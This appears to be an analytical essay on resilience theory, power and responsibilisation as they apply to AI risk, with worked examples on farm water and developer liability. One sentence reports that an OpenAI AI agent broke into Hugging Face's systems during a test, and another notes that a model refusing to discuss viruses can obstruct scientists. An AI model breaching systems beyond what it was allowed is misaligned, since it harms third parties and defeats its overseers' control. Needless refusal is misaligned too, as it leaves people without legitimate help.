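Anthropologists had argued about this decades earlier. In the 1960s, many of them explained customs by how they helped a population live within the limits of its environment. The best-known example is Roy Rappaport's *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), about a society in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. When the pigs became too numerous, people slaughtered them at a large ritual feast. Rappaport saw the ritual as an adaptation that brought the ratio of pigs to people back to what the land could support. In the language of resilience theory, the ritual was a feedback that kept the system in its regime.

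This kind of explanation works only if a community acts as a unit. Rappaport and others thought that Melanesian communities had clear enough boundaries for environmental limits to shape their institutions. But according to Fabinyi and colleagues, later research on kinship and land showed otherwise. In most Melanesian societies, people can claim land through descent or by living on it and using it, and a claim based on residence can eventually become as strong as one based on descent. Marriage ties the groups together in complicated ways, so several people may have a good claim to the same plot. Once timber, minerals and coastal fish became valuable commodities in the post-colonial era, rival claims divided communities deeply.

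Suppose a resilience analyst arrived during such a dispute and asked whether the community could absorb the shock of a new mine. The analyst would first have to decide who belonged to the community and who could speak for it. Either decision could favor some claimants over others, even if the analyst only meant to define the system's boundary.

Other customs that look like environmental management also have different origins. Some Pacific communities open and close fishing grounds because of deaths and feasts, whatever the state of the fish stocks. People in coastal Ghana revere certain forests because ancestors and leaders are buried there, and the forests help maintain social order. These customs may still protect fish and trees, but a conservationist who mistakes them for conservation schemes may overlook the people they exclude and not understand why they sometimes fail to protect anything.

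### A steadier harvest and more failed farms

The same difficulty can arise when AI improves farming. In a hypothetical region, a few large farms and 1,000 smallholders take water from one river, and one year in five is dry. The large farms start paying for an AI service that forecasts dry spells and advises them when to pump and store water. The smallholders, who live downstream, then get less water in dry years than before, and they cannot afford the service or reservoirs of their own.

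| | Before AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Large farms, normal year | 80,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
| Large farms, dry year | 56,000 tonnes | 72,000 tonnes |
| Smallholders, normal year | 20,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Smallholders, dry year | 14,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Fall in total harvest in a dry year | 30% | 18% |
| Smallholders who go bankrupt in a dry year | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

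An official who measured the resilience of the total harvest would see a large improvement. But a smallholder's chance of going bankrupt within ten years would rise from about 18 to 57 per cent, assuming every dry year brings the same risk.

The bankruptcies could even improve the official's figures. Suppose the large farms buy the land of the 400 smallholders who fail in the first dry year, and farm it as they farm their own. The next dry year then reduces the total harvest by only about 15 per cent, because less of the land belongs to people without stored water. If the bankrupt families leave the region, they also disappear from its statistics.

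In a dry year, the AI service raises the large farms' harvest by 16,000 tonnes and lowers the smallholders' by 4,000. The large farms could therefore compensate the smallholders in full and still be better off. Whether they do depends on water law and how much say the smallholders have in it, and the harvest figures show neither.

The figures also do not show what caused the losses. The smallholders might have lost just as much if they had used a free version of the service that gave bad advice because its developers had trained it on data from large farms. Better training data would help in that case, but it would not help smallholders whose neighbours had taken the water, who would need a limit on pumping upstream.

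The region may still be right to accept the AI service, because the extra 12,000 tonnes in a dry year might keep food affordable for poor people in the towns, who could easily outnumber the smallholders. But that benefit isn't guaranteed. Fabinyi and colleagues cite a study of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, where the food system stayed resilient at the expense of the most vulnerable people's access to affordable food. The Dhaka researchers found this because they looked specifically for trade-offs between the city and the people in it.

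### Can researchers add power to the theory?

A resilience theorist could reply that the theory already deals with several scales at once, so an analyst can report that the region has become more resilient while its smallholder households have become less so. Fabinyi and colleagues anticipate a more ambitious reply, that the trade-off disappears over a long enough period because a system that sacrifices what its people value will eventually undermine itself. That may happen in some places, but the large farms in the example could do well indefinitely without the smallholders. Even where the trade-off does disappear, the short-term losses matter to the families who suffer them.

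Matin and colleagues tried to make fairness part of the concept. They searched for papers published between 2005 and 2015 that combined "resilience" with words such as "equity", "power" and "justice", added some later work, and kept 171 papers after screening. From these they drew four themes:

- **Subjectivity:** how people's identities and histories affect what they can do and how they see themselves. In Mexico, for example, researchers found that most people they asked thought of development as a better life for themselves or their families, which might make collective action harder.
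- **Inclusion:** who takes part in decisions.
- **Scale:** how decisions at one level affect people at another.
- **Transformation:** whether people can change the conditions that put them at a disadvantage.

Equitable resilience, as Matin and colleagues define it, takes into account that some groups are more vulnerable than others and have less power, knowledge and money. It starts from how people see their own situation and what they think needs to change. Matin and colleagues call this a middle-range theory, more general than a working hypothesis but still specific enough to test. They want aid agencies and disaster planners to use it alongside their existing indicators. In the farming region, officials would have to ask the smallholders what they stood to lose before choosing total harvest as the measure of success.

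The review gathered papers that already mentioned power or fairness, so it cannot show how often ordinary resilience projects consider either. But the field's leading institution has accepted much of the criticism. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Address power imbalances to foster equitable resilience* warns that resilience projects can reinforce the systems that make people vulnerable, for example when a city displaces poor residents to build an exclusive climate-friendly neighbourhood. It also describes fossil fuels and mining as highly resilient sectors that cause harm. Others have proposed changes for particular fields. In *The power to define resilience in social–hydrological systems*, for example, Dewulf, Karpouzoglou and colleagues work towards a "power-sensitive resilience framework" for water systems.

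Critics can answer that adding a variable for power leaves the framework unchanged. This follows from Cote and Nightingale's complaint about putting facts into a model. Suppose a researcher improves a forecast of the region's harvest by including the share of land that smallholders own. The model now includes inequality, but a bankruptcy still matters only if it affects the harvest. If large farms make the harvest steadier, anyone using the model to stabilise the harvest will have a reason to make land ownership even more unequal.

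The critics are right about additions of this kind, but researchers can also change what the model is supposed to preserve. If they replaced total harvest with the number of households still farming, the same data would count against the AI service. The definition from Matin and colleagues allows for this because it starts from what the people affected think. But the definition can't settle what to preserve if large farmers and smallholders want different things. They would need a fair way to decide, and inviting everyone to a meeting may not provide one. A study that Matin and colleagues cite found that stronger groups tend to dominate such institutions unless the state helps the main parties form coalitions.

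Power can also affect which facts go into the model. *Power in resilience and resilience's power in climate change scholarship*, a review that draws on feminist political ecology, stresses that it matters whose knowledge researchers use and at what scale they study a problem. Fabinyi and colleagues suggest that researchers ask about conflict from the outset, use fieldwork to learn what resilience means to the people concerned, and record who gains and who loses. They would prefer more dialogue between disciplines to one improved model of everything.

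### Power in an assessment of AI's environmental risks

Schön and colleagues give power a much larger role than most analysts of AI and resilience do. Their assessment, published in December 2025, sorts the systemic environmental risks of AI into three levels:

| Level | What it includes | Examples from farming |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | Concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure, opaque technology | Private companies hold much of the data and expertise |
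| Risk amplification mechanisms | Rebound effects (greater efficiency leads to greater production), dependence on past choices, biased models and others | Farmers overproduce and come to rely on AI tools |
| Manifested impacts | Material harm, loss of local knowledge, cascading failures, erosion of resilience | Bad advice damages harvests, and farms grow fewer kinds of crop |

Schön and colleagues argue that power becomes concentrated because modern AI needs so much computing, data and money that few companies can develop it. Most of these companies are in rich countries, far from many of the people who suffer the environmental damage. They call this distance a "cognitive buffer" because it keeps decision-makers from seeing the consequences of their decisions.

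The structural conditions reinforce each other. Powerful companies lobby against environmental rules, and weak rules allow them to compete by passing costs on to others. Competition gives them a reason to keep information secret, and secrecy makes customers more dependent on them. Schön and colleagues cite the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act as evidence of the companies' political influence, because they weakened environmental provisions that the European Parliament had proposed.

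Schön and colleagues avoid the problem with adding a variable by placing power among the causes of harm and the erosion of resilience among the results, so a reader can see who they think made people vulnerable. Their remedies also go beyond helping people cope. They want to democratise access to data, models and infrastructure and give people a part in decisions about AI.

For their case study of farming and biodiversity, they interviewed a specialist in national biodiversity data and an expert on food and water security policy. The policy expert feared that data and money for training would go mainly to wealthy countries and relatively wealthy farmers. Galaz and colleagues had also worried about unequal access, but this expert saw the gap widening within countries as well and thought it might grow too fast to close. Farmers could forget traditional techniques, come to depend on an AI tool,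 and suffer badly if they lost access to it.

The biodiversity specialist explained that those who control data limit what others can know. In Germany, private firms survey wildlife for environmental impact assessments but usually give the results only to the client. Volunteers collect other records, mostly along roads and paths, so these records partly reflect where people went to look for birds. An AI system trained on such data could give poor advice about places that few people visit, even if its developers did not intend to favour anyone.

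Schön and colleagues offer their six interviews only as illustrations, and their method limits the evidence further. Their questions followed the framework, and one of the researchers sorted the answers into categories taken from it. The interviews could therefore illustrate the four structural conditions but were unlikely to reveal that a different set would fit better. The farming experts talked about smallholders, but none of the people interviewed was a smallholder. By Fabinyi and colleagues' standard, the study covers power but leaves out the views of some of the least powerful people.

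Another weakness of the cycle of structural conditions is that it contains only links that make matters worse, like the gradual scenarios that Jedlička criticises. A competition authority, a farmers' cooperative or a cheap model that anyone could run might weaken the cycle. Schön and colleagues mention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek achieved competitive performance with a fraction of the usual computing power. They use this to show that ever-larger models are a choice, but it also suggests that the barriers protecting the largest companies can fall.

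Some power lies outside large companies. If an aid agency gave a Melanesian village an AI tool for registering land, the first family to enter its claim might gain an advantage over its neighbours. An analyst who divided the world into technology companies and "local communities" would probably miss that.

### Scores for whole countries

The objection applies more strongly to analyses that score a whole country. The trial of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* on Australia recorded 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people. A country would get that figure whether every district had 2.5 beds per 1,000 or half the population lived in districts with four and half in districts with one. In the second case, an attack that filled the hospitals would affect the two halves of the population very differently.

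Including inequality in the index only partly solves the problem. The Global Health Security Index already includes it, but a high score for laboratories can offset a low one for inequality. Separate scores for regions and income groups, or at least for the group that would fare worst, would be more informative. They would also require more data, and recent figures were hard to find in the Australian trial even for the country as a whole.

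A national figure is still appropriate for some purposes. If a laboratory detects a new virus early, the warning can benefit the whole country, so dividing the laboratory's capacity among income groups makes little sense. Distribution among groups matters more once officials have to decide who gets the first vaccines.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis concerns an even larger unit, the global system. Her 2040 scenario treats extreme inequality as one of the pressures that bring the collapse closer. If AI had already ruined some people's lives, that would count towards the risk only if it helped to destabilise everyone else. This limit is reasonable for a hypothesis about existential risk, but it means that a government could reduce the risk of collapse without doing much for the people AI had ruined.

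More attention to power could strengthen her argument. She needs to explain why societies would fail to correct harms that build up over many years, and one possibility is that the companies and governments profiting from surveillance or automation would block the correction. Schön and colleagues describe such a process for environmental rules. Researchers could look for evidence of it in AI by checking whether regulators act more slowly on harms when the companies responsible spend more on lobbying, after allowing for how serious and complicated the harms are.

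## Does building resilience shift the burden away from AI developers?

A company that profits from a harmful AI system could lobby against rules to stop the harm. It could also leave everyone else to prepare for it. If hospitals buy better backups, banks buy fraud filters and parents learn to recognise fake videos, the damage may fall without the company changing anything. Critics of resilience policy use the term "responsibilisation" for shifting the duty to manage a risk onto others in this way.

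Critics of resilience thinking make one claim about where its political appeal came from and another about what happens when governments ask people to be resilient. The second claim matters more for AI, and it could be true even if the first is false.

### Holling and Hayek

Walker and Cooper (2011) argued in *Genealogies of resilience* that resilience had spread so quickly from ecology to finance, development aid and national security because of its "intuitive ideological fit" with neoliberalism, a political preference for markets over state planning. They compared Holling with Friedrich Hayek, an economist who in his later work treated the market as something like an ecosystem.

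Hayek held that governments cannot plan an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people, and only market prices bring it together. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he argued that attempts to control the economy would fail and might cause crises. A year earlier, Holling had asked managers to admit their ignorance of the future and build systems that could absorb whatever happened. Both men distrusted models in which a system returns smoothly to equilibrium, but Holling was criticising the industrial exploitation of fisheries and forests, while Hayek was criticising state intervention. Hayek also used his Nobel lecture to dismiss environmentalists' warnings about the limits to growth.

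Walker and Cooper acknowledge that Holling never cited Hayek, so they are claiming that his ideas resemble Hayek's, not that he took them from Hayek. They think Hayek's influence made officials receptive to resilience. That may be right, but we can infer little from it about any particular policy, because people can distrust forecasts and still want strict rules. A regulator who cannot predict which AI models will be dangerous has a reason to demand more tests before release. After the financial crisis of 2007, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the financial system to an ecosystem and likewise concluded that regulators should test banks against more extreme scenarios, whereas Hayek had used complexity to argue against regulation.

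The evidence from American security policy is more worrying. The government's 2007 homeland security strategy held that nobody could foresee every threat and that Americans must accept some risk as permanent. According to Walker and Cooper, officials also treated disasters such as Hurricane Katrina as opportunities to remake cities, and the rebuilding of New Orleans excluded poor African Americans. Even if nobody can prevent every disaster, it does not follow that the poorest residents should lose their neighbourhoods.

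### From coping to acquiescence

Joseph (2013), in *Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism*, examined policy documents and argued that although resilience is presented as being about systems, in practice it is a way of governing that emphasises individual responsibility, especially in "Anglo-Saxon" policy. Finkenbusch (2022), in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*, sets out the steps of this argument. Governments describe the world as too complex to predict or control, then tell individuals and communities that they can still do well by showing initiative and adapting, so people look to themselves for help instead of the state. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, extends the argument to international aid and intervention, where past failures become a reason to shift still more responsibility onto the people governed.

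Some researchers welcome shifting responsibility to communities. Finkenbusch contrasts critics of British counter-terrorism policy, which asked everyone in a city to help manage the risk, with a disaster-recovery scholar who praised poor communities for rebuilding with little outside aid. People can cite the finding that neighbours help each other as a reason to respect local knowledge or use it as an excuse to send less money.

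Advice about technology can also shift responsibility in this way. Two contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a chapter of the Elon University expert study, object to this shift. Stefaan Verhulst, a data policy specialist, says that early advice on digital well-being told people to limit their screen time, even though companies had designed the products to be hard to resist. Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law, argues that resilience to AI has to be "institutional, legal and collective", because individuals cannot control systems that other people designed elsewhere.

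The political theorist Mark Neocleous goes further, writing in *Resisting Resilience* (2013) that "resilience is by definition against resistance", a line quoted in *How not to talk about resilience?* (2013), a blog post about the dispute that followed. In a later talk, medico's *Political Imagination* (2015), he argued that workers learn to "bounce back" from wage freezes and benefit cuts instead of organising against them, so that resilience training replaces political struggle and people stop imagining alternatives.

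An employer who replaces staff with AI might well rather offer a workshop on coping with change than negotiate. But employees who attend can still join a union, and workers with savings can strike for longer. Since coping can make opposition possible as well as displace it, the claim that it displaces opposition "by definition" is too strong.

A more modest version of the complaint is easier to defend. In *A social theory of resilience*, Mckeown, Bui and Glenn (2021) accept that evacuation plans and shelters are legitimate and necessary, but object that concentrating on the response draws attention away from the causes of vulnerability, particularly when the disaster comes from society rather than nature. If officials describe a financial crash as unforeseeable, nobody has to ask who took the risks that led to it. Talk of an "AI wave" that workers must learn to ride could have the same effect,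 even though the companies that build the models and the employers that buy them are easy to name.

### Does it matter who promoted the idea?

One reply to the claim about origins is Finkenbusch's observation that resilience came to seem like common sense without any particular group promoting it. David Chandler, who edited the journal *Resilience*, raised a related doubt in *Pre-emptive strike*, his exchange with Neocleous. He asked why resilience spread so quickly if it merely serves neoliberalism, which was apparently doing very well without it. Neocleous answered that adopting the concept would weaken socialist and feminist criticism.

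An AI developer gains when customers pay for their own protection, even if the developer did nothing to promote the idea. The lack of a plot therefore weakens the claim about where the idea came from, but hardly affects the claim that it shifts the burden away from developers.

One reply is that the effects of resilience vary. Humbert and Joseph (2019), in *Introduction*, an overview of a set of papers, deny that resilience has a single logic. Joseph, whose earlier work had made the responsibilisation critique, still sees a strong link between resilience and neoliberalism. But the papers also describe vulnerable people using resilience in struggles against colonialism, and far-right groups using it to defend their supremacy. Corry (2014), in *From Defense to Resilience*, also objects to blanket condemnation. He accepts that resilience can form part of neoliberal security policy, but finds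 that using it to manage global environmental risks can directly challenge neoliberal ideas.

If the effects vary, critics have to examine each AI resilience programme separately to find out who does the work, who pays for it, and whether it makes developers more or less careful.

### Who acts and who pays at each step

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for putting more effort into adapting society to AI and relying less on controlling the models. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI already in circulation, from controls on what AI can do and who can get it. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

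They argue that controls on capabilities will work less well as AI becomes cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3. A government can supervise a few large developers, but supervising thousands of small ones would be difficult and intrusive. Safeguards can also fail, because some developers leave them out, small teams can strip them from models with downloadable weights, and thieves can steal a model. Even when restrictions work, they also block beneficial uses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may hinder a terrorist, but also scientists trying to cure a disease.

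The argument is stronger for old capabilities than for new ones. Many organisations can now match GPT-3, but far fewer can build today's most capable models. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules for models near the frontier may remain workable. They also want companies to release these models in stages, which would give others time to prepare before small developers catch up.

Their framework follows a harm through five steps. The table applies it to spear phishing, one of their examples. The last column, which is not part of their framework, shows who would normally pay unless a law or contract required someone else to.

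| Step | Possible intervention | Who acts | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development: a company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse | Developer | Developer |
| Diffusion: other people get access | Staged release, closing abusive accounts | Developer | Developer, through lost or delayed sales |
| Use: a criminal sends the messages | Avoidance: penalties, detection, hiding staff contact details | Police, courts, possible targets | Taxpayers and possible targets |
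| Initial harm: an employee gives away a password | Defence: spam filters, training, limits on access | Possible targets | Possible targets |
| Impact: the criminal uses what the password unlocks | Remedy: insurance or compensation | Insurers, governments | Policyholders and taxpayers, with victims bearing the rest |

Developers bear the burden of the first two steps, while other people bear that of the last three. Moving effort from controlling capabilities to adaptation therefore shifts the burden away from developers by default, even if nobody intends it.

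A law can shift the cost of resilience to someone else even if the same people still do the work. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes for victims of cyberattacks. If hospitals funded such a scheme, it would only spread the costs among possible victims, but a government could make AI developers fund it. In their recommendation on funding, Bernardi and colleagues name governments, philanthropists and private organisations, but don't say how to divide the cost. They also want governments to give AI companies incentives to develop defensive tools. If those incentives were subsidies, taxpayers would be paying developers for protection against a danger that AI had created.

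Road safety is a good precedent for sharing the work of reducing AI risk between developers and the rest of society. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and drink-driving laws changed how people drove, but manufacturers also had to build cars with seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. Road-safety campaigns were not treated as a substitute for these features.

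Neocleous might object that adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, takes for granted which AI systems exist and how far they spread. The definition does, but they present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Some of their proposals are also forms of resistance. To prevent a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, they suggest keeping AI out of some high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, and removing harmful systems from positions of power, much as competition authorities act against abusive companies.

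### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

In the OpenAI Foundation's statement of June 2026, Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and cities debated whether to abandon it. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to turn on a light.

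Several of these measures put the burden on suppliers, even though the comparison seems to suggest that society's job is to adapt to whatever technology arrives. Building codes restrict what builders may build, and cities did not make electricity safe by relying on customers to avoid bare wires. Zaremba writes that no general-purpose technology "ever made itself safe", but companies can make their products safer, and laws can require them to. The statement calls for independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and safety standards, but proposes no legal duty or liability for developers.

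Critics also have reason to be suspicious of the funder, because the Foundation's wealth depends on its large stake in OpenAI's business, whose products may cause some of the harm. This gives it a financial reason to prefer remedies that let AI spread over remedies that hold it back. Organisations hoping for a grant might also hesitate to campaign for stricter rules on OpenAI. These incentives do not show that a particular grant is bad, but they are a reason to want other funders as well.

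The programme's content partly answers the concern that resilience shifts the burden away from developers. It covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety means more work at the developer's end. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check whether companies deploy them safely, and either could make things harder for OpenAI. The cybersecurity programme is intended to focus on organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves, since large companies can already buy protection. It would pay for a small hospital's defences, whereas responsibilisation would leave the hospital to cope alone.

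How well that answer works depends on how the money is divided, and the statement does not break down its grants of more than $130 million by the four areas. Independent evaluators could put real pressure on developers if they received a large share, but if they received very little, the programme would mostly help other people prepare.

In September 2026 OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Two months earlier, during a test, one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Here a developer is paying for other people's defence, the opposite of what critics of responsibilisation fear. But the company chose the amount and the recipients, and it does not automatically owe more if its next model is more dangerous.

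### When public defence makes a developer less careful

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the losses. An example with invented figures shows how resilience spending could encourage this.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million a year on basic safeguards or $35 million on strong ones. The chance that criminals use its model for a major cyberattack is 15 per cent a year with basic safeguards and 5 per cent with strong ones. An attack would cause $1 billion in damage. Courts would make the developer pay for half of it, because victims can prove the model's role in only half of their losses.

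The developer's expected yearly cost is its spending on safeguards plus its expected liability. With basic safeguards this comes to 10 + 0.15 × 500, or $85 million. With strong ones it is 35 + 0.05 × 500, or $60 million, so the developer chooses strong safeguards.

The government then spends $20 million a year on public cyberdefence, which cuts the damage from an attack to $400 million. The developer's half falls to $200 million. Basic safeguards now cost it 10 + 0.15 × 200, or $40 million, and strong ones 35 + 0.05 × 200, or $45 million. The developer switches to basic safeguards, and attacks become three times as likely. Each attack does 60 per cent less damage, but expected damage still rises from $50 million to $60 million a year.

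Liability or a levy on developers can change the outcome. All amounts in the table are expected yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Safeguards chosen | Developer pays | Victims pay | Taxpayers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public defence, half liability | Strong | 60 | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Public defence, half liability | Basic | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Public defence, full liability | Strong | 55 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
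| Defence from a flat levy of 20, half liability | Basic | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Defence from a levy of 20 with strong safeguards or 40 with basic ones, half liability | Strong | 65 | 10 | 0 | 75 |

Public defence is a good investment if the developer keeps its strong safeguards, because it lowers the total cost from $85 million to $75 million. If the developer switches to basic safeguards, the total rises to $90 million and only the developer is better off. Full liability prevents this by making the developer pay for all the remaining damage, which brings its own costs to $55 million with strong safeguards and $70 million with basic ones.

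A flat levy takes the cost of the defence off taxpayers, but the developer still chooses basic safeguards because it owes the same levy either way. To change that choice, the levy has to be higher for developers with weaker safeguards, and in this example any difference above $5 million is enough. A regulator would then have to tell strong safeguards from basic ones, and the effort to assess Microsoft from its public documents suggests this is hard to do from outside. Voluntary grants have the same weakness as the flat levy, because once a company has promised a fixed sum, making its models safer doesn't reduce what it has to pay.

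Public defence also means that liability has to be stricter to have the same effect. The share of the damage that the developer must pay before it prefers strong safeguards rises from just over 25 per cent to just over 62.5 per cent. A government that improves its defences without tightening its liability law may therefore lose some of the benefit to weaker safeguards.

Real developers also worry about their reputations and about regulation, so they may respond less to liability than the developer in the example. But it is plausible that they might relax, since Gandhi and colleagues themselves suggested matching a model's safeguards to a country's defences. That would be sensible if the developer bore all the losses from a mistake.

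The danger disappears if the developer faces no liability, perhaps because it is abroad and no court can reach it. Such a developer chooses basic safeguards with or without public defence, and the defence cuts the total from $160 million to $90 million. This supports Bernardi and colleagues, who recommend adaptation partly because many future developers will be beyond regulators' reach. Public defence is most likely to backfire with large developers that courts can reach but only partly hold to account.

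Liability has limits even for developers that courts can reach. A company with only $200 million can't pay more than that, so making it liable for the full $400 million would give it the same incentives as making it liable for half. A government could require such a company to buy insurance, and an insurer that charged more for weak safeguards would restore the incentive to strengthen them. Insurance wouldn't help with a catastrophe so large that it bankrupted the insurer or left nobody to make a claim. For those risks, a levy that varies with the developer's safeguards has an advantage because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong.
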